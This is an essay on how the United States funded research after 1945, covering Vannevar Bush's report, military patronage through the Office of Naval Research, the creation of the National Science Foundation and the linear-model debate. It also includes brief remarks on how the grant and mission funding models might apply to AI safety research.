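# Science, the Endless Frontier and military patronage: two ways to fund research after 1945, and what they suggest for AI safety

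## What does a government decide when it pays for research?

Before 1940 the United States government paid for very little university research. That changed during the Second World War, and when the war ended Americans had to decide who should pay for university science in peacetime and who should choose its subjects. In his report *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed the government's wartime research, called for a civilian foundation guided by scientists. Congress argued about the foundation for five years. Meanwhile, the Office of Naval Research (ONR) and the armed services paid for much of the research at universities.

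Two models for funding research emerged in the United States after 1945. In the grant model, a civilian agency with no operational task funds topics that scientists propose and other scientists judge. The standard American example is the National Science Foundation (NSF), which Congress created in 1950. In the mission model, an agency with an operational task, such as defence, funds research that it expects to serve that task. The Office of Naval Research (ONR) is the standard example, though an imperfect one, because the Navy often let scientists choose what to study. Governments that want to fund research on artificial intelligence (AI) safety can borrow from either model.

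### Why governments pay at all

Economists usually justify public funding of research by pointing to market failure, meaning that private firms, each acting sensibly, will do less research than would be good for everyone. Two economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, gave the argument its standard form. Richard Nelson published "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow published his version in 1962.

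Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treats research as the production of information, which is an unusual good to sell. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has it without paying. He can also copy it and undercut the seller. Discovering a fact costs the same whether one factory uses it or a thousand do, so any price above the cost of passing it on will exclude someone who could have used it without adding to the cost of discovery.

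Arrow gives the example of a metal that elaborate tests show to resist high heat. Suppose, using invented figures, that the tests cost a firm $10 million. The result is worth $6 million to the firm in its own products, $14 million to other manufacturers who learn of it, and $20 million to inventors who examine chemically related metals and find better ones. The tests would produce $40 million in total value for society, but the firm would lose $4 million, so it does not run them.

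A patent helps a little. If it lets the firm collect $7 million in royalties from the other manufacturers, the firm takes in $13 million and goes ahead, but the royalty deters some manufacturers who would have used the metal had the knowledge been free. The firm still can't collect the $20 million. Arrow notes that in principle the inventor who looks at related metals should pay something for the hint, and so should anyone who benefits from what he finds. But no patent law that tracked who owes whom would be workable.

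Now suppose the firm studies a deeper question, such as why some metals resist heat at all. The answer might also be worth $40 million, with $1 million of it in the firm's own products, $3 million in other people's, and $36 million in later research. Even if the firm collected all of the first two sums, it would have only $4 million to set against its $10 million cost, so a patent would no longer make the project worthwhile. This is why Arrow expects firms to underinvest in research, and to underinvest most in the most basic kind.

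Risk also discourages firms from funding research. Nobody can predict what research will find, and a firm cannot sensibly insure itself against failure, since a researcher who gets paid for failing has less reason to succeed. A large corporation can run many small projects and use the successes to cover the losses from the failures, which Arrow calls an imperfect solution. Nelson's 1959 paper had argued that a company with many product lines has a better chance of using what basic research finds, because the results tend to be useful in unexpected areas.

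The argument for government funding has had serious critics. Terence Kealey, who comes from biomedical research, holds that government money is wasteful, badly directed and unnecessary, because industry and philanthropy would support the research that society needs. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, replies that in Kealey's own field, private firms develop virtually all modern drugs but rely heavily on knowledge from publicly funded research. This is a fair point, but it shows only that public research has been useful, not that private funders would have stayed away if the government had never paid. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) grants that the theoretical objections are serious, but concludes from the empirical record that the presumption of market failure still stands.

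The Cato Institute (2020) complains that war pushed the British and American governments into funding research. This is hard to dispute in the American case. Nelson and Arrow wrote almost two decades after the US government began funding research on a large scale, so their theory cannot be the reason it started, though it may still be a good reason to continue.

In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) himself objects that "markets do this badly" is a thin explanation of why universities do basic research. He calls such an explanation "at best incomplete" because it leaves out how scientific communities work and what universities were already for. He credits his earlier work with identifying one positive reason, that university scientists are much more in the habit of publishing their findings than company scientists are.

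Market failure is a reason for somebody other than a profit-seeking firm to pay for research, but it gives almost no guidance on how to do so. A government might not need to fund research directly. Garber and Romer point out in *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research* that it can also strengthen property rights so that firms earn more from their discoveries. If it does choose to pay, Arrow says, it must work out how much to spend and how to get good value, and he regards choosing which contracts to let as a more serious problem than choosing the method of payment. He advises starting many lines of inquiry, because nobody knows early on which will succeed, and dropping the weaker ones as evidence comes in.

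### Grants, contracts and kinds of research

An agency uses a contract to buy something it has specified, which the contractor must then deliver. A grant supports work that the recipient has proposed. The recipient must make an honest effort and report the results, but won't be sued if the experiment fails.

Research contracts have always fitted this scheme poorly, because the seller cannot promise a discovery. Charles Hitch, also of RAND, describes how military aircraft contracts changed in a comment printed with Arrow's chapter. Before the war, the Army Air Corps announced the kind of aircraft it wanted, and companies built prototypes with their own money. The winner got a production order, and the losers lost what they had spent. By Hitch's time, a new aircraft or missile cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, and no company could carry the risk. The Air Force instead chose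 among drawings, then paid the winner's costs plus a fee. Such a contract already resembles a grant in some ways. Arrow compares it to hiring a professional, where the client buys the seller's best judgement with no guarantee of a specific result.

Basic research aims to understand something, without a particular application as its goal. Applied research aims to solve a stated practical problem. For example, testing metals to find one that will not melt in a furnace is applied research, while asking why some metals withstand heat better than others is basic research. A single project can have both aims. The political scientist Donald Stokes used the term "use-inspired basic research" for work that seeks fundamental understanding because it is needed to solve a practical problem.

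The transistor shows how practical work can lead back to basic research. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley concluded that something was wrong with the theory, went back to work on it, and eventually won a Nobel Prize. Nelson recalls that studying this case ended his belief that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses.

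One more term: peer review is the judging of proposals by other researchers in the field.

### What the war changed

American universities built their laboratories with money from private donors, philanthropic foundations, state legislatures and fee-paying students, according to a talk by Stokes recorded in Columbia University's *Science The Endless Frontier 1945-1995* (1994). The federal government did science too, but largely in its own establishments, such as the Geological Survey, or through the agricultural experiment stations. Between the wars, many scientists were openly hostile to federal support because they expected control to come with it.

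In June 1940, as France was falling, Bush took President Roosevelt a one-page plan for a committee of scientists to work on weapons, and Roosevelt approved it. At its first meeting, on 2 July, the National Defense Research Committee decided to hire universities and companies instead of running its own laboratories. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) calls this a radical move for its time. A year later the committee became part of a larger agency under Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered military medicine.

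OSRD's budget grew from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43. By the middle of 1946 it had spent more than $536 million on over 2,500 contracts, by Gross and Sampat's count. That is over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, and ten to a hundred times what the whole government had previously invested in research. Blevins (2020), in *NSF and postwar US science*, gives slightly lower totals of nearly half a billion dollars and 2,300 contracts, and lists MIT, Caltech, Harvard and Columbia as the four largest academic contractors. MIT's radar laboratory alone employed over 4,000 people at its peak. Ten states received 90 per cent of the spending.

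Universities had to promise surprisingly little. An OSRD contractor agreed to investigate a given problem and report his findings by a set date. The contract stated the objective in general terms and left the method to him. Contracts were short, often six months, with an informal understanding that good work would earn an extension. OSRD also did something new by paying overhead, the share of a university's general running costs that a project uses up. Gross and Sampat, borrowing a historian's phrase, call these agreements "part contract and part grant".

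Even so, OSRD was not a patron of basic research. Its divisions mostly wanted working devices and treatments. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's senior colleagues, thought basic research should be done before a crisis.

OSRD was an emergency agency, and its purpose ended with the war. Its short contracts would run out, and the universities had no other patron of that size. According to the Cato Institute, Bush feared that the corps of scientists he had recruited would break up. Roosevelt had already asked him, in November 1944, what the government could do in future to aid research by public and private organisations. Stokes describes broad agreement at the end of the war that the money should continue. The scientists, however, wanted much less government control over the content of research than they had accepted in wartime, so the funding needed new terms.

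### Five choices

People who argued over the terms of government research funding tended to support or oppose whole packages, whether civilian or military, free or directed. These packages contain at least five separate decisions.

When a government pays for research, it first decides what purpose the money should serve. The second decision is who picks the topics. These two are easy to confuse. An army that wants fewer soldiers sick with malaria has a definite purpose, but it can pursue that purpose by ordering tests of a particular compound or by asking physiologists what they think is worth trying. The third decision is who judges the proposals, and the fourth is whom the agency answers to when Congress or the public asks what it got for the money. The fifth is who may see and own the results.

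| Choice | Grant model | Mission model |
|---|---|---|
| Patron's purpose | To advance knowledge and train researchers | To serve an operational task, such as defence |
| Who picks the topics | Scientists, in their proposals | The agency, often through a programme manager: an employee who defines a research programme, selects its projects and can stop them |
| Who judges proposals | Other researchers in the field, by peer review | The programme manager, with whatever outside advice he wants |
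| To whom the agency answers | The elected government, often with a board of scientists in between | The department whose task it serves, and through it the elected government |
| Who may see and own the results | Anyone may read them; the researcher or university usually holds any patent | The agency may restrict publication and may claim the patent or a licence to use it |

Real agencies mix the columns, as OSRD did from the start. Its purpose was military, but its medical committee waited for laboratories to send in proposals. The committee passed these to more than thirty committees of medical researchers, who consulted Army and Navy doctors and gave each proposal a letter grade. It usually funded what they recommended. Medicine had not seen peer review on this scale before. On the weapons side, ideas came from OSRD's own civilian sections, the services or Allied governments. The leading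 committee voted on them every week, and Bush made the final decision.

Ownership of inventions also varied among OSRD's own contractors. The agency's first patent clause gave the government sole power to decide who would own an invention, and several companies refused to sign it. A second clause gave the contractor the first right to patent and the government a free licence for military and national defence purposes. OSRD kept the first clause for its medical contracts and for the big university laboratories, such as MIT's, where the government had supplied much of the equipment and staff.

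The NSF has also combined features of both columns. Its early reliance on panels of scientists and postal reviews, which Blevins describes, seems to fit the left-hand column closely. But France Córdova, a later director, notes in her foreword to the 2020 reissue of Bush's report that the NSF has since funded many programmes with a view to transferring technology to industry. Bush would have left more of that work to industry.

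AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, find out when they do not, and limit the harm. One researcher might study what happens inside a model when it gives a false answer, while another looks for ways round its safeguards before criminals find them. Arrow's argument applies at least in part, because when a company learns to catch such failures in its own model, its rivals and the public also benefit without paying. A government that steps in faces all five choices. It may want to protect its own military systems or to protect everybody. It can publish a list of problems or wait for proposals, and it can leave the judging to programme managers or to outside researchers, some of whom may work for the companies whose models are under study. It can put the programme under a defence ministry or a science agency. The fifth choice is unusually hard, because a published method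 of breaking safeguards helps attackers as well as defenders, and because a few companies own most frontier models, the most capable of their time, and can refuse to let outsiders examine them. The United States has already tried one mixture of military and civilian patronage. AI Forge, a university research programme announced in June 2026, is sponsored by both the NSF and DARPA, the defence research agency.

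## What did Science, the Endless Frontier propose?

Roosevelt asked Bush four questions in a letter of 17 November 1944. How could the government publish what its wartime scientists had learned, as soon as military security allowed? How could it continue the wartime work in medicine? What could it do to aid research by public and private organisations? And could it find and train enough young scientists to keep American research at its wartime level?

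The historian I. Bernard Cohen, who had helped with the background research for the report, later asked Bush who had written the questions. Bush answered, "I wrote the letter," as Cohen told a conference at Columbia University in 1994. According to the National Science Foundation's own history, Bush manoeuvred to get the request partly to counter a rival plan from Senator Harley Kilgore.

Bush appointed a committee for each question and sent his answers to President Truman in July 1945, because Roosevelt had died in April. His own text was only 34 pages long. The committees' reports followed as appendices, which Bush did not expect many in Congress to read.

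### Four answers

Bush wanted a board with equal numbers of scientists and military men to decide which wartime secrets to release. He thought foreign scientists would eventually rediscover anything the Americans withheld, so secrecy would slow research at home in the mere hope of holding others back.

Bush pointed out that the Army's death rate from disease had fallen from 14.1 per thousand in the First World War to 0.6 in the Second, and he credited basic research done before that war. He asked for grants to medical schools and universities, whose income from endowments and donations was shrinking. The grants would support all of medicine and its underlying sciences, because he expected treatments for heart disease and cancer to come from discoveries in unrelated subjects.

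To support research in general, *Science, the Endless Frontier* mainly proposed that the government pay for basic research in universities. Its smaller proposals included that Congress make clear that companies could deduct research costs from their taxable income, and that a permanent board of independent scientists advise the government on its own laboratories.

Bush reported that about 150,000 more students would have earned bachelor's degrees in science and technology if not for the war. His committee proposed 6,000 new undergraduate scholarships and 300 new graduate fellowships every year, which would support 24,000 undergraduates and 900 graduate students at a time. Recipients would join a National Science Reserve, and the government could call them up for scientific work in a war or other national emergency. The committee also warned that overly generous scholarships might draw able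 people away from other work the country needed.

### The argument for basic research

Bush's case for funding university science has five premises:

1. New products and processes rest on new principles.
2. New principles come from basic research.
3. Industry will not do enough basic research.
4. The United States can no longer get it from Europe.
5. Basic research goes best where scientists are free to choose their subjects, which mostly means in universities.

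If all five are true, the government has good reason to pay universities for basic research and to leave them to run it.

Bush mostly asserted the first two premises. He called basic research "scientific capital", a fund on which practical applications draw. He noted that millions of people in 1939 worked in industries that had not existed twenty years earlier, such as radio, air conditioning, rayon and plastics. This shows that new industries matter, but not that basic research started them. Bush did not trace the history of any of the four.

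His allies had better examples of research that proved useful in ways nobody had planned. Cohen recalled that Karl Compton, the president of MIT, used to say that a nineteenth-century government that wanted brighter lighthouses would have paid for research on fuels, wicks, mirrors and lenses. It would never have paid anyone to study the twitching of frogs' legs or wave wires in front of magnets, yet that research led to electric current. Hybrid corn was another favourite example. Researchers interested in the evolution of maize inbred it for generations and got scrawny plants with few kernels. Nobody who wanted a bigger harvest would have continued, but a different group of scientists later crossed these weak lines and produced a highly successful crop.

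Cohen acknowledged that a fund-raising body of the National Academy of Sciences had commissioned him in 1941 to write a book of these stories as a "propaganda tool" for basic research. A collection of successes can show that curiosity-driven research sometimes produces useful results, but not how often, or whether a more practical programme would have made the same discoveries.

Bush supported the third premise with figures on annual research spending from 1930 to 1940. Industry's spending rose from $116 million to $240 million, and the government's spending on its own scientific research rose from $24 million to $69 million. Nearly all of this was applied research. Universities' spending rose from $20 million to $31 million, while that of independent research institutes fell from $5.2 million to $4.5 million. Bush said that applied spending had grown from six times the combined total for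 universities and institutes to nearly ten times. The ratios from his own figures are 5.6 and 8.7, but the gap did widen.

A widening gap does not necessarily mean a shortage, however. University research grew by half during the Depression, and Bush never said how much basic research a given amount of applied work needs. He asserted that industry would neglect basic research because it is noncommercial by nature, but he gave no economic argument for this. Nelson and Arrow provided one more than a decade later.

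Bush's fourth premise was that a nation that depended on others for basic knowledge would be slow in industry and weak in trade. He conceded that Americans had done very well in the nineteenth century by building on European discoveries, but Europe now lay in ruins. Stokes, speaking at the Columbia University conference, found the premise hard to reconcile with that history. America had made its greatest industrial strides while borrowing European science, and Japan had since done the same. Bush's premise was reasonable in 1945, when few other countries could afford the research. It is much weaker as a general rule, because a country can use a published discovery wherever it was made.

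The fifth premise, the one scientists cared about most, was that progress comes from what Bush called "the free play of free intellects", working on subjects they have chosen themselves. The *New York Times* argued the opposite in an editorial on 7 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Hiroshima. It said that professors who disliked planned research had "something to think about now", because the Army had stated a problem, put organised teams on it, and in three years produced an invention that might have taken scientists working alone half a century.

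Bush had already explained in his report why planning worked so well in wartime. "We have been living on our fat," he wrote. The wartime laboratories had used up a stock of knowledge built by earlier basic research and had not replaced it. Many of the leading developers of radar, for example, had spent the years before the war studying the atomic nucleus. This is a good explanation, but it shows only that somebody has to rebuild the stock, not that scientists do this best without a plan.

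Bush's colleagues disagreed about whether research should be planned. In *A Road Not Taken*, Backhouse and Maas (2017) reconstruct the work of the committee, chaired by the geographer Isaiah Bowman, that answered Roosevelt's third question. The paper contrasts two views of science held among the committee's advisers and allies. Conant wanted to give individual geniuses the conditions in which they would flourish. Compton had in mind a researcher on a long collaborative experiment, which needed an intelligent planner. Both men feared political control, but Compton didn't think planning was the same thing.

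### The National Research Foundation

Bush proposed that about nine people control the money. The President would choose them for their interest in the work and their ability to promote it, and none could hold another government post or represent a special interest. They would serve unpaid for four years, elect their own chairman and appoint the agency's director. They would oversee five divisions of at least five members each, and would choose those members after hearing recommendations from the National Academy of Sciences.

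All of them could keep their private jobs, as long as they took no pay from a profit-making organisation that the foundation funded. The restriction did not cover universities, so a professor could help govern the foundation while his university received its grants.

Bush insisted on five principles, whatever else Congress changed. The foundation should have stable funds, with commitments of five years or longer, so that researchers could plan ahead. Its leaders should be chosen only for their understanding of research and education. It should fund work at outside organisations and run no laboratories of its own. Universities and institutes should keep control of their policy, staff, and the method and scope of their research. The foundation should answer to the President and Congress.

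To reconcile the universities' freedom with accountability, Bush proposed making the foundation answerable for how it distributed money, with the usual audits and reports, but not for the content of the research. Bowman's committee had wanted even more distance from politics and, according to Stokes, proposed a large endowment that Congress would add to only at long intervals. Bush instead proposed funding the foundation through the ordinary budget, but kept the idea that the board rather than the President should appoint the director.

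Bush also wanted a single agency, although his committees had recommended several. "Science is fundamentally a unitary thing," he wrote, and he expected medicine to gain from advances in chemistry. Some of the scientists whom Cohen and his colleagues consulted worried that if one foundation held nearly all the money, an unorthodox researcher it turned down might have nowhere else to apply. A few proposed having two foundations. Bush hoped that private donors would keep giving, which would have left such a researcher another source of funding, but he conceded that federal money might drive some of them away.

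The foundation would negotiate its contracts without inviting bids, since the cheapest research is not necessarily the best. The government would normally get a free licence to use any patent that resulted from the work, and the researchers would not have to patent anything.

Bush gave "very rough" estimates of what all this would cost, in millions of dollars a year:

| Part of the foundation | First year | Fifth year |
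|---|---|---|
| Medical Research | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Natural Sciences | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| National Defense | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Scientific Personnel and Education | 7.0 | 29.0 |
| Publications and Scientific Collaboration | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Administration | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **33.5** | **122.5** |

Even the fifth-year total was $20 million less than OSRD had spent in 1942–43. Almost a quarter of that total would have gone to scholarships and fellowships, which came under Scientific Personnel and Education.

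### A civilian division for military research

Bush proposed giving defence as much money as the natural sciences in the first year. By the fifth year defence's share would have fallen to about a sixth of the budget, but it would still have received $20 million, as much as medicine. He called the government's duty to support military research "inescapable", because the work was secret and expensive, and much of it had no commercial value.

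Science, the Endless Frontier proposed dividing control of military research between the armed services and civilians. The Army and Navy would keep improving their existing weapons, while civilians would direct long-range research that applied the newest science to military needs. The proposed foundation's defence division would have about five civilian members and one representative each from the War and Navy Departments. Congress would fund the division directly, and it could start projects that the Army and Navy had not requested.

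Bush was trying to preserve a way of working that had succeeded in the war. Harvey Brooks, a physicist and science policy scholar, described many wartime advances as solutions looking for problems. They began in the laboratory, and scientists and officers found military uses for them as they worked together. The scientists eventually persuaded the military to describe its general problems instead of ordering particular devices, so that the scientists could work out what weapons would help.

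Bush accepted a military purpose but did not want the military to pick the topics. He also argued more generally against putting basic research under any department with other work to do, because such a department is always under pressure to produce something tangible and "research will always suffer when put in competition with operations." This is a direct and plausible objection to the mission model, but Bush supported it only by remarking that industry had learned the same lesson years before.

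Bush may not have avoided the problem by moving the work to a civilian agency. Stokes thought that a foundation with duties almost as wide as OSRD's would have faced "intolerable pressure" as it tried to meet all of the government's scientific needs. It would first have given up the idea of research done without thought of practical ends.

### Did Bush believe in the linear model?

Later critics have mostly attacked the first two premises, which they call the "linear model" of innovation. In this model, basic research leads to applied research, then to development, and then to production. The historian of science Gerald Holton compared it to an assembly line, in which an idea starts in a scientist's head and passes through a series of stations. The model implies that a society that wants innovations should fund basic research.

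Cases that don't fit are easy to find. Inventors developed the steam engine before physicists had established thermodynamics, as Engineering Outcomes' *A better mythology for science?* points out. Stokes's example was Irving Langmuir, who became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components made by General Electric and other firms. No scientist had seen such surfaces until manufacturers produced them. Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for working out their physics, and his research also gave General Electric valuable patents.

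Bush called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress" and wrote that industrial development would eventually stagnate if the country neglected basic research for long. This claim is about what technology needs in the long run. It doesn't imply that every invention begins with a scientific discovery, so the steam engine isn't a counterexample. Donald Hornig, a chemist who had been President Johnson's science adviser, made a similar point in a comment at the Columbia University conference. He thought Bush must have learned from his wartime experience how basic and applied research contribute to each other.

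Stokes agreed that nothing in the report was as crude as the linear model, which "came afterwards". But he found it hard to read Bush as saying anything except that science drives technology from outside, even if indirectly. I. Bernard Cohen's recollections support this reading. He could not remember anyone in his circle in 1945 considering that postwar industry might owe more to mechanical improvements or better management than to new basic science.

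The historian David Edgerton goes further than Hornig. In his 2004 essay "'The linear model' did not exist", he argues that the model was largely created by its critics. By his account, no serious student of innovation ever proposed it as a theory; academics assembled it later so that they could offer something more sophisticated, and attributed it to Bush, who had only been arguing for more support for one part of the nation's research.

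Edgerton adds in *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons* that no academic "would be seen dead" advocating the linear model, and that most scholars define their position against it. For example, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg wrote in 1991, "Everyone knows that the linear model of innovation is dead," in a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022). He called the model naive and simplistic in the extreme, but he named nobody in the passage who believed it.

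Edgerton thinks the idea behind the model can be harmful, though. He finds it in standard histories of invention, which go straight from a few glamorous fields to the atomic bomb and biotechnology. Particle physics and molecular biology were a tiny part of twentieth-century academic research (Edgerton, 2008). Chemistry was the largest academic science for most of the century, but the standard histories largely leave it out, along with academic engineering and medicine. People who would never defend the linear model can pick it up from this choice of examples.

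The NSF set out the linear model in its second annual report, in the early 1950s, which counts against the claim that critics invented it. The report, quoted in Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear*, describes a "technological sequence" of basic research, applied research and development, in which "each of the successive stages depends upon the preceding." Stokes called this the most "flatfooted, simple-minded" statement of the linear model ever printed. The model also suited the NSF's interests, since its job was to fund basic research.

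*The Linear Model of Innovation* (Godin, 2006) instead traces the model to industrialists, consultants and business schools, with economists joining in later. Government statisticians then began to count spending as basic research, applied research or development, which made the sequence look like a fact. Parts of the idea are older than Bush's report. Maurice Holland, who promoted industrial laboratories between the wars, described a "research cycle". According to *The Linear Model of Innovation (II)* (2013), this turned a common but vague argument into something like a theory.

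Edgerton seems right about Bush, and right that scholars have put a lot of effort into attacking a position that few of their colleagues hold. He is less convincing on whether the linear model existed, since a government agency stated it outright and used it to defend its budget. People still credit Bush with the model or blame him for it. The White House report *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026) attributes the sequence to him under the heading "The Linear Model No Longer Holds".

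Bush's premise survives only as the weaker claim that technology would eventually run down without new science. Works in Progress rejects the naive version of the model but accepts that science is in an important sense the foundation for invention. This claim doesn't help much in setting a budget, because it is compatible with spending $50 million a year on the natural sciences, half that, or ten times as much. When someone at the Columbia conference asked what measures could guide the scale of public investment in research, Stokes replied that there were none and never would be.

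### Bohr, Edison and Pasteur

Stokes attacked the distinction between basic and applied research, on which Bush's argument depends. Bush wrote that basic research "is performed without thought of practical ends". Many readers took this as a definition and came to picture research as a line with basic work at one end and applied work at the other, so a more basic project had to be less applied.

Louis Pasteur does not fit anywhere on that line. He wanted a fundamental understanding of disease and fermentation, and he studied them in silkworms, sheep, chickens, milk, wine and vinegar because farmers and manufacturers were losing money. Stokes said that every study the mature Pasteur did was applied, even as he founded a new branch of science. Putting him in the middle of the line would suggest that he was moderately interested in each aim, when he was fully committed to both. Stokes therefore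 replaced the line with two separate questions, whether the researcher seeks fundamental understanding and whether he has a use in mind.

| | No use in mind | A use in mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| **Does not seek it** | Stokes left this box unnamed, but said it was not empty | Pure applied research (Edison) |

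Niels Bohr had no immediate use in mind when he looked for a model of the atom, while Thomas Edison cared only about use. Edison once noticed an odd electrical effect when he heated a filament in a vacuum, and he wrote it down in his notebook. He might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had tried to explain the effect, but he was in a hurry to sell electric light.

Bush had noticed work like Pasteur's. In his introduction, he described much of the research in government agencies as "intermediate" between basic and applied. He wrote that almost all of it had practical objectives, yet it often involved long-term, fundamental investigation. Stokes thought Bush was mistaken to treat such work as a halfway point.

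If Stokes is right, a patron who cares about results can have good reason to fund basic research. In 1978, President Carter asked his cabinet secretaries which research questions mattered to the nation. One answer was what physical processes govern the climate, which would also make a good subject for a physics thesis. Stokes's scheme also undermines the warning from Bowman's committee that applied research drives out pure research. This can be a general law only if the aims of pure and applied research always compete, and in Pasteur's work they did not.

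The scheme has a practical weakness because it sorts research by the researcher's motives. Two people can run the same experiment for different reasons, and grant applicants can describe their reasons in whatever way the funder prefers. A Senate committee recognised this problem in 1993, when it told the NSF to make at least 60 per cent of its annual research "strategic" and warned it "not to shroud curiosity-driven activities" under that label.

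Stokes also doesn't refute Bush's argument about operating agencies. Pasteur shows that one scientist can pursue understanding and usefulness together, but Bush was worried about the scientist's employer, who has ships to run or an army to supply and wants results for the money by next year. Whether such an employer would leave a scientist like Pasteur alone for long enough depends on how agencies behave, and the Navy would soon provide some evidence.

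## Why did the National Science Foundation take five years to create?

Few people who testified to Congress after the war doubted that the government should pay for basic research. In October and November 1945, a Senate subcommittee under Harley Kilgore, a Democrat from West Virginia, helped to question 100 witnesses and found scientists and research managers almost unanimous in their support. According to its findings, in the Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *National Science Foundation* (1946), Americans had spent about $270 million on research in 1938, but only a seventh of it on basic research. Europe had produced 113 Nobel laureates in chemistry, physics and medicine, and the United States only 18.

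Bush and Kilgore disagreed mainly about who should control the new foundation. Bush wanted scientists to run it, while Kilgore wanted it run by an official who answered to the President. They also disagreed about patents, the geographic distribution of funds, and support for applied research and the social sciences.

### Kilgore's plan

Kilgore had no scientific training and became interested in science in 1941, while serving on Senator Harry Truman's committee investigating the defence programme. His first bill, in August 1942, would have drafted every scientist and laboratory not already doing war work. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Postwar Organization of Science*, he won support from the American Association of Scientific Workers, whose members thought OSRD had overlooked many chemists, biologists and medical researchers. The much larger American Association for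 the Advancement of Science described his next bill, in 1943, as the regimentation of science.

Bush sent Kilgore a 12-page letter about the 1943 bill. As Blevins describes it, his main complaint was that Kilgore wanted to advance science for military preparedness, while Bush thought its first purpose was to increase human knowledge. Bush's own proposal for a foundation, two years later, included a defence division.

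By February 1945 Kilgore had dropped conscription and was circulating a draft bill for a peacetime "National Science Foundation", the name Congress eventually used. According to the Wilson Quarterly, he wanted the government to plan its research around social purposes such as helping small businesses, controlling pollution and bringing cheap electricity to the countryside.

Bush had OSRD staff draft a rival bill without consulting Kilgore, and Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington introduced it on 19 July 1945. Kilgore reportedly felt "double-crossed" and introduced his own bill the following Monday.

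### Five disagreements

| Question | Kilgore | Bush | The Act of 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the director? | The President | A part-time board | The President |
| Who owns patents? | The public, with exceptions for firms that had invested their own money | Usually the researcher or his employer, with a free licence for the government | Vague wording that both sides could accept |
| Should money be spread geographically? | Yes, partly by formula | No, it should go to the best researchers | No formula, but the foundation must avoid "undue concentration" |
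| Does the foundation fund applied research? | Yes | Mainly for medicine and defence | Its stated duty is to support basic research |
| Does it fund the social sciences? | Yes | He left them out | The Act doesn't name them, but "other sciences" could include them |

Kilgore's subcommittee wanted a single full-time head so that the President, Congress and the public would know whom to hold responsible. It also thought Bush's board would break a sensible rule, because the professors on it would have kept their university jobs. Federal law barred people with private employers from government posts whose decisions might affect those employers. Members of the Maritime Commission, for example, had to cut all financial ties with shipping companies three years before they took office.

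Bush feared that a presidential appointee would let politics into the choice of research. He did not accept that his board would be unaccountable. According to JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace*, he told Congress in 1947 that the foundation should be "fully responsible to the people", by which he meant Congress. Congress could cut the foundation's budget if it disliked the results, but that is a clumsy way to correct one bad decision or remove one bad director.

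Many scientists disagreed with Bush. The historian Jessica Wang, quoted in JSTOR Daily, describes liberal and left-wing scientists who hoped for "a healthier relationship between science and society" than they expected from either the national security state or Bush's elite. They thought voters should set the aims of research, and that presidential control would let them do so. But their plan depended heavily on who was President, because one who cared mainly about weapons could have used the same power to get more of them.

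Kilgore's subcommittee argued that anyone should be free to use an invention the public had paid for. A firm that had already put its own money into the invention could keep some of the commercial rights, but the agency still had to try to find a contractor who would do the work without this concession. The subcommittee said no witness had disputed the basic principle, but the firms that had refused OSRD's first patent clause would probably have disliked these terms too.

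The rule would have covered research paid for by any federal agency, not just the foundation. This helps explain why the two houses described the same bill so differently. The Senate committee said the bill did not revise existing patent laws. A House committee, quoted in the *Legislative History of the National Science Foundation Act of 1950*, said it would have made "extensive changes" to them for inventions the government had helped finance.

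The geographical formula applied to a quarter of the non-defence research budget. If that budget had been $40 million, the 48 states, Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico would have shared $10 million. They would have divided $4 million equally, about $78,000 each, and the other $6 million by population. A state with 1 per cent of the population would have received about $138,000 in total, and one with 10 per cent about $678,000, which is about five times the money for ten times the people. All the money shared under the formula had to go to public colleges and universities.

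Bush wanted to pay the best scientists wherever they were. That is probably the right approach if a foundation's only aim is to produce the most new knowledge this year. Kilgore's formula was a way to build up universities that had never had the chance to compete, and wartime spending had left most of them further behind. His bill gave quality some protection by letting the head of the foundation reject proposals that fell below its standards. Mills (2021), in *To Reshape Federal Science Funding, Lawmakers Should Look to the Past*, suggests that spreading money out may also be good for science, which tends to flourish when a few entrenched institutions do not dominate it.

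Mills also writes that Bush wanted the agency to fund basic science, while Kilgore wanted it to fund applied research and development. That description of Kilgore fits his early bills better than his later ones. By 1946 his subcommittee was calling basic science "the primary need" and recommending applied research in only two fields, health and defence, both of which Bush had also provided for.

According to the Wilson Quarterly, Kilgore wanted to include the social sciences because people then widely regarded them as tools for sharing the benefits of technology more fairly. His subcommittee gave a more cautious reason, that they already helped almost every department of government. It admitted that nobody had studied what research these fields needed, so it proposed to start with a few topics, such as the effect of scientific discoveries on general welfare. The full committee promised that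 any social studies the foundation supported would be "in fact scientific in character", apparently to reassure some senators.

### The case against a government agency

Frank Jewett, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, doubted that a federal agency should hold the money, as both plans assumed. The Academy is a private society of eminent scientists that advises the government. In November 1944 the Secretaries of War and the Navy asked it to set up a Research Board for National Security, half officers and half civilians, to keep scientists working on military problems after OSRD closed. Most of the committee that suggested the board saw it as a stopgap until Congress created a federal agency, but Jewett hoped to make it permanent.

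He told a House committee in January 1945 that it would be "highly dangerous" to legislate in a hurry for an agency that would be "devilishly hard to modify or eliminate", whereas the Academy could change its own board whenever experience showed a need. He thought the main argument for a federal agency was that it would get money more easily, which he called a very questionable basis for organising national defence.

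Jewett was right that government agencies are hard to abolish. But he objected to federal control and accepted federal money, and was willing to let Congress pay the Academy directly. When the Bureau of the Budget, the President's budget office, suggested making the board's members unpaid government officials, he refused, partly because conflict-of-interest laws would then have applied to them.

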